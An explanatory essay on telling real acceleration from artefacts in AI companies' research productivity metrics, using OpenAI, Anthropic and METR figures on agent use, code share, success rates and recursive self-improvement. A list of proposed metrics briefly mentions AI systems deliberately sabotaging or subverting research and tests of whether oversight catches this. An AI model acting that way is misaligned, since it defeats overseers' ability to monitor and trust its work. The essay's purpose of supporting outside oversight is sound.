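# How to detect a real acceleration in noisy productivity metrics

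## What acceleration means and why it is hard to see

Productivity metrics are an organization's counts of its own work, such as sales per employee, lines of code or experiments per week. Detecting an acceleration means showing that the work itself has begun to grow faster, which a rising count alone does not show. The problem has become pressing at AI companies, whose products now do part of the research for the next generation.

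In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a figure of this kind. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, in this case mostly programming. The figure measures how long the agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculated that it equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, added up over agents that run at the same time. Six hours stuck on a broken script count as much toward that total as six hours spent finding a real improvement. Two days after the release, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the agents were producing more than three days of "research output" for every day that the humans worked, which OpenAI had not measured.

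The 3.1 ratio alone doesn't show that research has sped up. We would also need to know the earlier ratio, which OpenAI says was below one until June. We would need to know how much an agent-hour accomplishes compared with a human hour, and whether that has changed now that people leave agents running all day. The ratio also rises if staff work fewer hours. Coverage matters too, because OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a "researcher", including some who manage projects, and its records miss part of the agent use. Agents also do only part of the research. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and experiments need computing power. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind metrics like this one.

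### Level, growth rate and acceleration

The 3.1 is a level, the size of a quantity at one date. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises over a period, so measuring it takes two dates. Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate, so measuring it takes at least three dates, to compare growth in one period with growth in the next. A metric that grows 10% every month is not accelerating, even though the amount it adds grows each month. Starting from 100, it adds 10 in the first month and more than 28 in the twelfth.

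On an ordinary chart such a curve bends upward all the time, and the latest months always look like a takeoff. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic chart, where equal ratios cover equal distances on the vertical axis, so going from 100 to 200 takes up as much space as going from 200 to 400. Steady percentage growth becomes a straight line, and acceleration appears as a place where the line gets steeper. A few series don't need a logarithmic axis. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for AI models that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. It has tended to rise by a fairly steady number of points a year, so a bend in it is visible on an ordinary axis.

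Suppose that a metric has been growing 10% a month and shifts, on some date, to 15%.

| Months after the shift | Old path | New path | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 110 | 115 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 132 | 9% |
| 3 | 133 | 152 | 14% |
| 4 | 146 | 175 | 19% |
| 5 | 161 | 201 | 25% |
| 6 | 177 | 231 | 31% |
| 12 | 314 | 535 | 70% |

This is a large change. The metric's doubling time falls from about 7.3 months to 5, and its line on the logarithmic chart becomes 1.47 times as steep (the ratio of the logarithms of 1.15 and 1.10). Yet a month after the shift, the metric is only 4.5% above its old path. A holiday, a deadline or one team's bulk job can move a monthly count by more than that.

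A one-time step can look much like an acceleration for a while. Suppose an organization opens its coding tool to one more department, the count jumps by 14%, and growth then continues at the old 10%. On the logarithmic chart, the line shifts upward and then runs parallel to its old path. After three months, this series and the one in the table are both 14% above the old path, and some noise in the readings would make them hard to tell apart. After a year, the series with the step is still 14% above the old path, while the one whose slope changed is 70% above it.

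Steps are common in this field because new models arrive on particular days. OpenAI's chart of agent spending per researcher levels off in early summer and then climbs steeply from late July. The programmer Willison (2026) guessed that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the climb could be a step that took researchers a few weeks to complete or the start of a steeper line. The chart ends in August, which is too early to tell which it was.

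More data can distinguish a one-time jump from a sustained acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, looks at the capability scores of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That explanation no longer fits once the series includes Anthropic's unreleased internal models, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. People outside the company lacked the data they needed to tell the two explanations apart.

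### From the work to the published number

Outsiders see only a published number, which is two steps removed from the research itself, where people and machines try ideas and discard most of them. First, because nobody can measure research progress directly, the organization records a proxy metric, a number that stands in for progress, such as lines of code. Then somebody chooses a definition, a period and a group of staff, and publishes a number. At either step, the number can change even if the work has not.

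Code is the easiest case to follow. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's developers produced on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a company survey of 130 employees in March 2026, the median guess was that the newest model multiplied output by four, and Anthropic thought the true figure was a bit lower. Estimates of the same change therefore range from eightfold to somewhat less than fourfold, depending on whether one counts code or estimates output.

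OpenAI's November follow-up to *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Agent usage is an input, much closer to spending than to discovery. Even the outputs include a proxy, lines of code changed.

Progress can also exceed the range a proxy can measure. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, rates them by time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated from Anthropic's own capability scores that Mythos would have a horizon of around 40 hours at 50% success, but the longest task in METR's benchmark took 30 hours. The benchmark could not show faster progress beyond that length. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities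 are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. Critics answer that ECI may be the wrong benchmark score to extrapolate from, and that Anthropic, which has released no comparable data, may be far ahead. The exact ratios probably deserve little weight, but Naam's selection argument seems sound. Benchmarks favor tasks that a machine can grade, and much real work is messier, so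 benchmark results can improve quickly while performance on real work improves more slowly.

Three questions follow from the chain, and most of the confusion over these figures comes from running them together:

- Did the number's trend change?
- Did the underlying activity change?
- Did AI cause it?

With enough data, statistics can establish whether the trend in a metric changed. Whether that reflects a change in the underlying activity depends on definitions, coverage and incentives. If a company starts to log subagents, the helpers that agents launch for themselves, the trend will look steeper even if the activity hasn't changed. To show that AI caused a real change, an analyst has to rule out other explanations, such as more staff or more computing power. OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as use of its coding agent spread, but the company noted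 that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

METR has made the most serious outside attempt to answer these questions. It studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR asked whether the growth rate of Anthropic's internal capabilities had risen, and how much of any rise was due to AI. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. It left open whether the same was true of messier work.

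The doubling is a central estimate with a wide range. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the sample includes other companies' models. At the low end, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. METR's attribution of about 80% of the current acceleration to AI is tentative, and outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that even people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

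### False alarms and detection delay

Anyone monitoring a noisy metric has to decide how large a departure is worth reporting. A lower threshold shortens the detection delay, which is the time between a real change and the report of it, but it also produces more false alarms, which are reports of changes that didn't happen.

As a rough illustration, suppose the monthly readings of the metric in the table are normally distributed around their path, with about two thirds of them within 10% of it. Someone who reports any reading more than 10% above the old path will typically catch the shift by the third month. But they will also raise a false alarm in about one of every six months without a real change, or twice a year, and colleagues will soon stop listening. Raising the threshold to 20% cuts false alarms to about one every three and a half years, but a typical reading doesn't exceed it until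 the fifth month. At 30%, a false alarm comes about once in sixty years, but detection typically takes six months, and the metric has more than doubled by then.

Moving the line reduces one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires less noise, more frequent readings, or several metrics whose errors have different sources. Real cases are harder than this one because the watcher has to estimate the old path from the same noisy readings.

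When Mythos came out ahead of trend in the spring of 2026, Todd acknowledged that it could be a fluke and pointed out that one data point has little effect on the best-guess trend. This caution is a sound guard against false alarms, but it delays the detection of a real acceleration. METR published its finding of a doubled pace in November. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 were already past the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If METR is right, the public heard nearly four months late. Waiting for enough data explains only part of such a lag, since an outside team also has to gain access, study the data and negotiate what it may publish.

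### Recursive self-improvement

A delay of four months matters much more here than it would for most productivity figures because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems make software improvements that yield more capable systems, which then make further improvements. Many copies of an automated researcher could work at once, around the clock, for as long as there was computing power to run them.

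If a company doubles its pace of research and stays there, its progress over time plots as a steeper straight line. A strong enough feedback loop would keep steepening the line. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

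The main question is whether an acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into stages. More capable models supply more research labor, the labor adds to the total research effort, and the effort yields more capable models. Davidson thinks the loop could stall between labor and total effort, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and extra labor can replace only so much of it. A doubled pace without a visible shortage of compute counts against the view that this limit binds early, but the limit could still bind later. Davidson considers a runaway far from inevitable.

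Companies and governments want early notice of an acceleration because they respond slowly, even when AI research speeds up. Developers have to know whether human reviewers can keep up with what AI agents produce, and whether to put more into safety research. Chan and colleagues point out that policymakers have to decide what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement. Some companies' safety policies already address acceleration. Anthropic's sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI.

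By default, outsiders would see little of this. The LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration* includes a warning from one of the people behind OpenAI's figures that, without disclosure, only a few leading laboratories would see recursive self-improvement happen. OpenAI has said that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It is less clear which metrics they should track. Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric perfectly tracks the automation of research or its effects, and they propose using many together so that the strengths of some offset the weaknesses of others.

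## What AI companies count, and how

To tell whether its research has sped up, a company can measure the work's inputs, its process (how people and agents do it), or its outputs. The input measures in OpenAI's November report were agent usage, the size of that usage relative to labor costs, and where researchers spent their time. The process measures were research activity and researchers' opinions of AI. The output measures were lines of code changed, experiments, and an index of model capability.

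Inputs are the easiest to record, since computers log most of them, but they are the least informative about progress. Capability scores are much closer to what people want to know, but they are available only once there is a model to test. The boundaries between these categories are a little arbitrary. OpenAI counts a researcher's hours as an input, but the split of those hours between writing code and checking an agent's code belongs under process.

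Most of the public figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released its figures in September and November 2026. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June and *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September. The table shows how the two companies construct their main metrics. A token is a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, and providers charge by the token. Merging code means accepting it into the shared codebase. Claude is Anthropic's family of models.

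| Metric | Numerator | Denominator | Population | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent spending (OpenAI) | Tokens used in a day, at list prices | None; the figure is the median researcher's | Everyone in the research organization | Usage data from most agent tools |
| Agent-workdays (OpenAI) | Agent running time, in eight-hour days | Human workdays | The research organization as a whole | Usage data from most agent tools |
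| Unaided success (OpenAI) | Delegated tasks finished with no human intervention | Delegated tasks of similar estimated length | Researchers' agent sessions | An AI classifier judges length and outcome |
| AI-led share of research (Anthropic) | Human working time of the tasks Claude leads | Human working time of all sampled tasks | About 15,000 tasks from July 2026 | Claude studies the tasks; a separate Claude grades them |
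| Code written by Claude (Anthropic) | Merged lines traced to Claude | All merged lines | Production code | Automatic attribution, with gaps |
| Code per engineer (Anthropic) | Lines merged per day | Engineers | Anthropic's engineers | Count of merged lines |
| Experiments (OpenAI) | Experiments run | Active experimenters | The research organization | Count kept since January 2025 |

### Agents, money and computing power

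By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures value tokens at the list prices outside customers pay, so they don't measure OpenAI's own costs, and they would change if list prices changed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives October figures of $2,400 a day at the median, up 62% from September, and $23,000 at the 90th percentile, up 105%. The October median amounts to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days.

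This growth is very large, but it isn't clearly an acceleration. The median rose 62% to $2,400, so it was about $1,480 in September. It therefore grew about 2.5-fold in the month or so after mid-August and 1.6-fold in the month after that. If OpenAI measured the same way in both reports, the median's growth rate fell. At the 90th percentile, spending grew about 1.6-fold and then doubled. Two intervals are thin evidence for either trend, but someone could support a slowdown or an acceleration by choosing the percentile.

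Spending can also rise without more agents running. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the increase could reflect more activity, a move to more expensive models, or changes in the models' behavior and in the harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Running time helps separate these causes. It averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), compared with the 3.1 per human workday in mid-August. Running time therefore less than doubled while the median bill quadrupled. The comparison is loose because running time is an average and the bill is a median, but it suggests that an agent-hour had become much more expensive.

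A few heavy users can dominate averages of this kind. In an account of how agents are transforming work, OpenAI reported that by June its users at the 99th percentile were regularly running more than 60 agent-hours a day. By then, agents across the research organization were working only about as many hours as the humans. Heavy use has since spread, and in October more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents.

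The other large input is computing power, and its measured change depends on which models are counted. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2%. Teams had mostly moved their chips to other models, but someone tracking Astra alone would have reported a collapse in research.

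### How people and agents divide the work

Measuring the research process requires a list of research tasks. OpenAI used a taxonomy that Epoch AI had modeled on O*NET, the US government's system for classifying the tasks in every occupation. The taxonomy splits AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources; designing research ideas and engineering specifications; building code and datasets; running training, evaluations and hardware; analyzing results; and communicating findings and decisions.

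OpenAI sorted its coding agents' tokens into these phases and their subdivisions. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, while high-level planning was still a tiny share. That fits OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities. But token counts are a poor measure of decision-making, since deciding to drop a project might take one paragraph, while building a data pipeline might take thousands of lines.

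Anthropic weights tasks by human working time instead. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the procedure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude grader placed the work on a scale, also from Epoch AI, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a broad prompt and humans only supervise. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least some collaboration with AI, and none of it was fully autonomous.

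Both companies also track how often agents succeed. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each delegated task would have taken a person and check whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

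In November OpenAI used a stricter test, counting only unaided successes. EconoTimes reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, and it warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. If researchers delegate more monitoring, the overall rate rises even if the agents are no better.

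Anthropic sorts its coding sessions by how open-ended the task is, and a Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic and OpenAI use different graders and define difficulty differently, so comparing this 76% with OpenAI's 35% doesn't show whose agents are more reliable.

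There is less data on how researchers spend their time. OpenAI classified contributions by research area and converted them into workweeks. The workweeks attributed to safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any area. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI linked this to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company calls the tally a proxy for where effort went. Because it only tracks the subject of the work, it doesn't show whether people now spend their days instructing and checking agents.

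Some of the more persuasive evidence is a fall in the daily number of new posts in one of the main internal channels where OpenAI's researchers ask other teams for technical help. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions moved. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The most likely explanation is that researchers now ask an agent, which saves time for them and for the people who used to answer. But more reliable infrastructure would also reduce the number of questions, and the post count doesn't adjust for the number of researchers.

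OpenAI also asked researchers how much they valued the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, The Rundown AI reports. The median answer for computing power was 30%. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that 60% of a team with the agents would produce as much as the whole team without them. That is about 1.7 times the output per person, but the question was hypothetical.

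Interviews added some detail about work that token counts measure poorly. Researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". Asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited humans, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, agents had begun contributing to research design within a single model generation, though a few recollections can't establish how much they contributed.

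### Code, experiments and capability

Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the figure at 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes automatically generated files that no human wrote. Chan and colleagues cite an earnings call in which Google's parent company said AI wrote 50% of Google's new code.

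Anthropic therefore has at least three automation shares for the middle of 2026: 90% or more of all code, over 80% of merged code, and 26% of research work by the AI-led measure. All three can be correct, because writing code is only one phase of research and an engineer can closely direct Claude through a task in which it writes every line. Comparing automation across companies requires using the same share for each, and the companies have not yet agreed on one.

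The best-known output figure is Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer, but accounts of it give different baselines. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic compares today's output with 2021–2025 in the introduction, and the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in the body. The Decoder gave the baseline as the period before coding agents. Output per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb, so an average that includes 2025 must be higher than the 2024 level. If output in 2025 averaged twice that of 2024, for instance, an eightfold rise over 2024 would be only a 6.7-fold rise over the five-year average. The 2024 baseline is probably the one to use, since Anthropic gives it where it describes the data.

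The quarterly chart runs from the second quarter of 2021 to the second quarter of 2026. After four flat years, the bars start rising in 2025, when Claude began to run code itself instead of suggesting snippets for an engineer to paste. They rise more steeply in 2026, as models began to work alone for longer. The bend in 2025 is an acceleration by any definition, since growth rose from roughly zero to a substantial rate. The bend in 2026 is less certain, because growth at a constant percentage rate can also look like a second bend on an ordinary bar chart. If output per engineer had doubled every six months from the end of 2024, it would have reached eight times its old level by mid-2026, with successive half-years adding one, two and four times the 2024 level.

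OpenAI counts lines changed per contributor, which usually includes edits and deletions as well as new lines. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) read the November charts as showing about an eightfold rise. The match with Anthropic's figure is probably a coincidence, because the companies define their measures differently. Grendel1209 also noticed that agent use had grown about tenfold since July, but experiments per researcher had nearly leveled out. The plateau is compatible with the record that OpenAI reported for August, because a series can reach a high and stay there. However, it means that two of OpenAI's own outputs point to different conclusions about whether research throughput is still rising.

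Several explanations could reconcile them. A shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments however fast agents write the code. Researchers might be running fewer but larger experiments, or the extra code might be going into tools and maintenance. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude did maintenance of this kind, shipping more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have done them without Claude, so the four-year estimate overstates the time Anthropic saved.

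One way to improve on counting lines of code is to estimate the labor they represent. Epoch AI did this from outside OpenAI, using the public code repository for Codex. For each accepted change, it asked three frontier models how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce the result without AI. It then added up each contributor's estimates by day. A small but growing fraction of these daily totals exceeded 24 hours. If the models fail to identify padding that an engineer could leave out, the totals include the time needed to write it, so their accuracy depends on the models' judgment.

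Companies can also give successive models the same test. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the faster code must pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Because the task stays fixed, changes in what researchers delegate can't affect the result. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

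Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the human's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This sample favors the models because it includes only moments when the human went wrong. In 127 other moments, when the human's move was strong, the models won about 20% of the time.

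### Fourteen proposed metrics

The companies chose these figures themselves. Chan and colleagues had published their own list in March 2026, before most of the figures appeared. It has 14 metrics in four groups:

- Experiments: AI performance on research tasks, the same tasks for humans and human-AI teams, tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage, evaluations of misaligned behavior, and compute efficiency.
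- Surveys: staff views on productivity, and the role of AI in high-stakes decisions.
- Operations: how researchers spend their time, defects in AI-generated work, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research.
- Organization: the number and performance of researchers, the distribution of compute, the capital share of spending, and lists of what AI systems may do without approval.

Many of these concern human oversight. Four bear closely on pace.

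Software would measure time allocation by classifying the activity on a researcher's screen, and companies would report the median and mean share of time for each activity. If people moved from writing code and running experiments to prompting agents and reviewing their output, Chan and colleagues would count that as strong evidence of automation. The software would not record thinking done away from the computer or distinguish an easy hour of review from an exhausting one. A change in company priorities could also change these shares.

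The capital share is the percentage of research and development spending that goes to computing. As AI takes over work from people, the share should rise. It is easy to calculate from ordinary accounts but hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing and $4 billion on everything else, for a share of 60%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a bigger model, the share rises to 75%, even though AI has not taken over any work from people.

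The distribution of compute would help distinguish automation of research from company growth. It divides a company's computing operations among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models for the company's own staff) and external deployment. A growing company runs more of both internal inference and external deployment, while automation of research should raise the ratio of internal inference to external deployment. However, a fall in customer demand would also raise this ratio.

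Compute efficiency comes closest to measuring progress itself. It is the yearly percentage reduction in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A 50% reduction means that the same result takes half the computing, a twofold gain. If the reduction is 50% every year, progress is fast but steady. In an acceleration, the reduction would grow, for example from 50% one year to 70% (a 3.3-fold gain) the next. The metric doesn't measure how high performance can go, and it can't separate AI's contribution from other causes. Some inventions also save proportionally more computing at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers, the design behind current language models, were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about 30 times as large. A company could therefore record a rising gain from an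 old idea just by buying more chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish parts of this list, including test results and staff surveys. OpenAI reports time by research area rather than by the activities that Chan and colleagues wanted to track. IT之家 reports that Anthropic disclosed how it split compute between AI development and safety research for one week, July 13 to 20, while OpenAI showed how it allocated chips to one type of training during the summer's restrictions. One week of data can serve as a baseline but can't show a trend. Neither company reports the full capital share or a yearly series for compute efficiency. OpenAI's comparison of agent usage with labor costs is related to the capital share but omits training compute.

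Commercial secrecy explains some of these gaps. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it shows competitors a company's resources and research productivity, and they suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment for a similar reason, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. It plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would also monitor the metrics Anthropic published in September.

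## Trends that bend without any real change

Suppose 100 researchers each merge 10 code changes a week, and a reorganization adds a team of 50 people who each merge 30. The average jumps from 10 to 16.7, although all 150 people are working as they did before. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is included. Changes in tasks, definitions, prices and grading can bend a trend in much the same way.

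### Who is in the average

An organization's average is the sum, over its groups, of each group's share of the people times that group's own average. Any change in it therefore splits into two parts:

change in average = Σ (share × change in group average) + Σ (group average × change in share)

The first sum is the within-group part and the second is the between-group part. The split is exact if the shares in the first sum and the group averages in the second are all midway between their old and new values. In the reorganization, the within-group part is zero. The original researchers' share falls from 1 to 2/3, which contributes 10 × (−1/3), or −3.3. The new team's share rises from 0 to 1/3, which contributes 30 × 1/3, or +10. Together they add up to 6.7, which is the entire rise.

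The result depends on how the analyst defines the groups. If senior staff replace junior staff inside a team, a split by team puts the effect of that change in the within-group part, where it looks like an improvement.

A total's growth rate can also rise because its composition changes. Suppose one team's agent use grows 5% a month and another's grows 20%, and the faster team starts with a tenth of the total. Total use grows 6.5% in the first month. A year later the faster team has 36% of the total, which is now growing 10.3% a month. On a logarithmic chart, the total curves upward until the faster team accounts for nearly all of it, and then its growth rate levels off near 20%. The total's acceleration is real and matters for chip purchases, but it isn't evidence of a feedback loop, because neither team's growth rate has changed.

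Revenue growth at the leading AI companies sped up partly because the mix of companies changed. Todd put their combined growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualized eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. This shift probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration. If Anthropic began 2026 with no more than half of the revenue, those steady rates would give at most sevenfold growth. Todd also reports that Anthropic grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold in the first three months of the year, so at least one company's own growth had sped up.

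The usual remedy is to follow a fixed cohort of people who were present throughout. In the reorganization, the line for the original 100 researchers would stay flat at 10. But a cohort's members gain experience, which raises their output whether or not AI helps. The cohort also leaves out new hires, who may use agents most, and it shrinks as people leave. If the people who leave differ from those who stay, the composition effect comes back.

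A productivity trend can bend because the people being measured have changed. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more software developers were declining to join METR's experiments because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up. The missing developers were probably among those AI helped most, so the estimated benefit was probably too low. Comparing this estimate with METR's earlier one would mix a change in the tools with a change in the people.

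### Which tasks people delegate

The same arithmetic applies to tasks and can even reverse a trend. In this example, agents get better at both easy and hard tasks while their overall success rate falls.

| Tasks | Success before | Success after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 85% | 50% | 25% |
| Hard | 20% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| All | 50% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The within-group part is +5 percentage points. The between-group part is −15, because a quarter of the work moved from tasks that usually succeed to tasks that usually fail.

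OpenAI's success rates could rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers changed which tasks they delegate. Sorting tasks into bands by length reduces this problem, but tasks within a band still differ. Suppose the two-to-four-hour band contained only the monitoring of training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and code for serving models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring's share of the band rose by 10 percentage points, the band's success rate would rise by more than 5 points with no improvement in the agents. For the rate to rise from 25% to 46% this way, monitoring would have to go from 0% to 39% of the band. A shift in delegation could therefore account for part of OpenAI's reported rise from 23% to 46%, but it would have to be very large to account for all of it.

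The success rates may also understate how much the agents have improved. OpenAI says researchers increasingly delegate higher-level tasks that take longer, and these may be harder than the older tasks in the same band.

An analyst can hold the mix of tasks constant by calculating a success rate for each type of task and weighting each type by its share of the tasks delegated in March. This fails for types that nobody delegated in March. It also can't correct for choices within a type. Researchers who learn which monitoring jobs an agent botches will keep those jobs for themselves, and the success rate for monitoring will rise. Giving successive agents the same set of tasks removes the researchers' choice, but the set will gradually stop resembling what people delegate.

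### Denominators and coverage

Anthropic calculates code per engineer by dividing by the number of "active contributors". Kwa, of METR, points out that Anthropic defines an active contributor as "a distinct author in the trailing twelve months". Someone who merged one small fix during that period counts as much as a full-time engineer.

A twelve-month window can make a one-time change show up again a year later. Suppose a company has 1,000 regular contributors, and one month 300 people from other departments try a coding agent, merge a line or two and never return. The denominator goes up by 30%, so average output per contributor falls by 23% and stays down. A year later, all 300 drop out of the window at once and the average jumps by 30%, even though nobody is working differently.

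Kwa thinks a fall in the number of contributors is unlikely to explain Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per contributor. With total code unchanged, the number of contributors would have had to fall by seven eighths. If agents have enabled salespeople and managers to contribute code, that number has grown instead, and the eightfold figure is too low.

OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter has a similar weakness. Agents may allow people who never ran experiments to run a few, which would raise the total number of experiments but lower the average per experimenter. That could be one reason Grendel1209 found experiments per researcher nearly flat in the November charts while agent use rose sharply. Publishing the numerator and the denominator separately would show whether this happened, but it would not measure the quality of the experiments.

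Coverage is the share of activity that the records capture. OpenAI attributes the gaps in its own records to how quickly researchers' tools change. Suppose a company's logs capture 70% of agent use, and over six months engineers connect more tools, raising coverage to 95%. This adds 36% to recorded use, or about 5% a month. Real growth of 10% a month would then appear as almost 16%, a larger change than the shift from 10% to 15% in the first section. When researchers adopt a new tool that isn't connected yet, recorded growth is lower than real growth.

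More complete logging can inflate a usage count only up to a limit. If the logs already capture more than half of all use, capturing the rest would less than double the count, so a tenfold rise must have some other main cause.

According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), OpenAI's June report on Codex used a random 0.1% sample of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their queries. Random selection makes the sample representative only of the people who opted in, and a change in who opts in could bend the trend.

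### AI graders

An AI grader such as OpenAI's makes two kinds of error when it judges outcomes, rejecting some successes and accepting some failures:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes accepted + (1 − true rate) × share of failures accepted

Suppose agents succeed on 40% of tasks, and the grader accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The measured success rate is then 42%. If an update makes the grader accept 25% of failures, the measured rate rises to 51% even though the agents have not improved.

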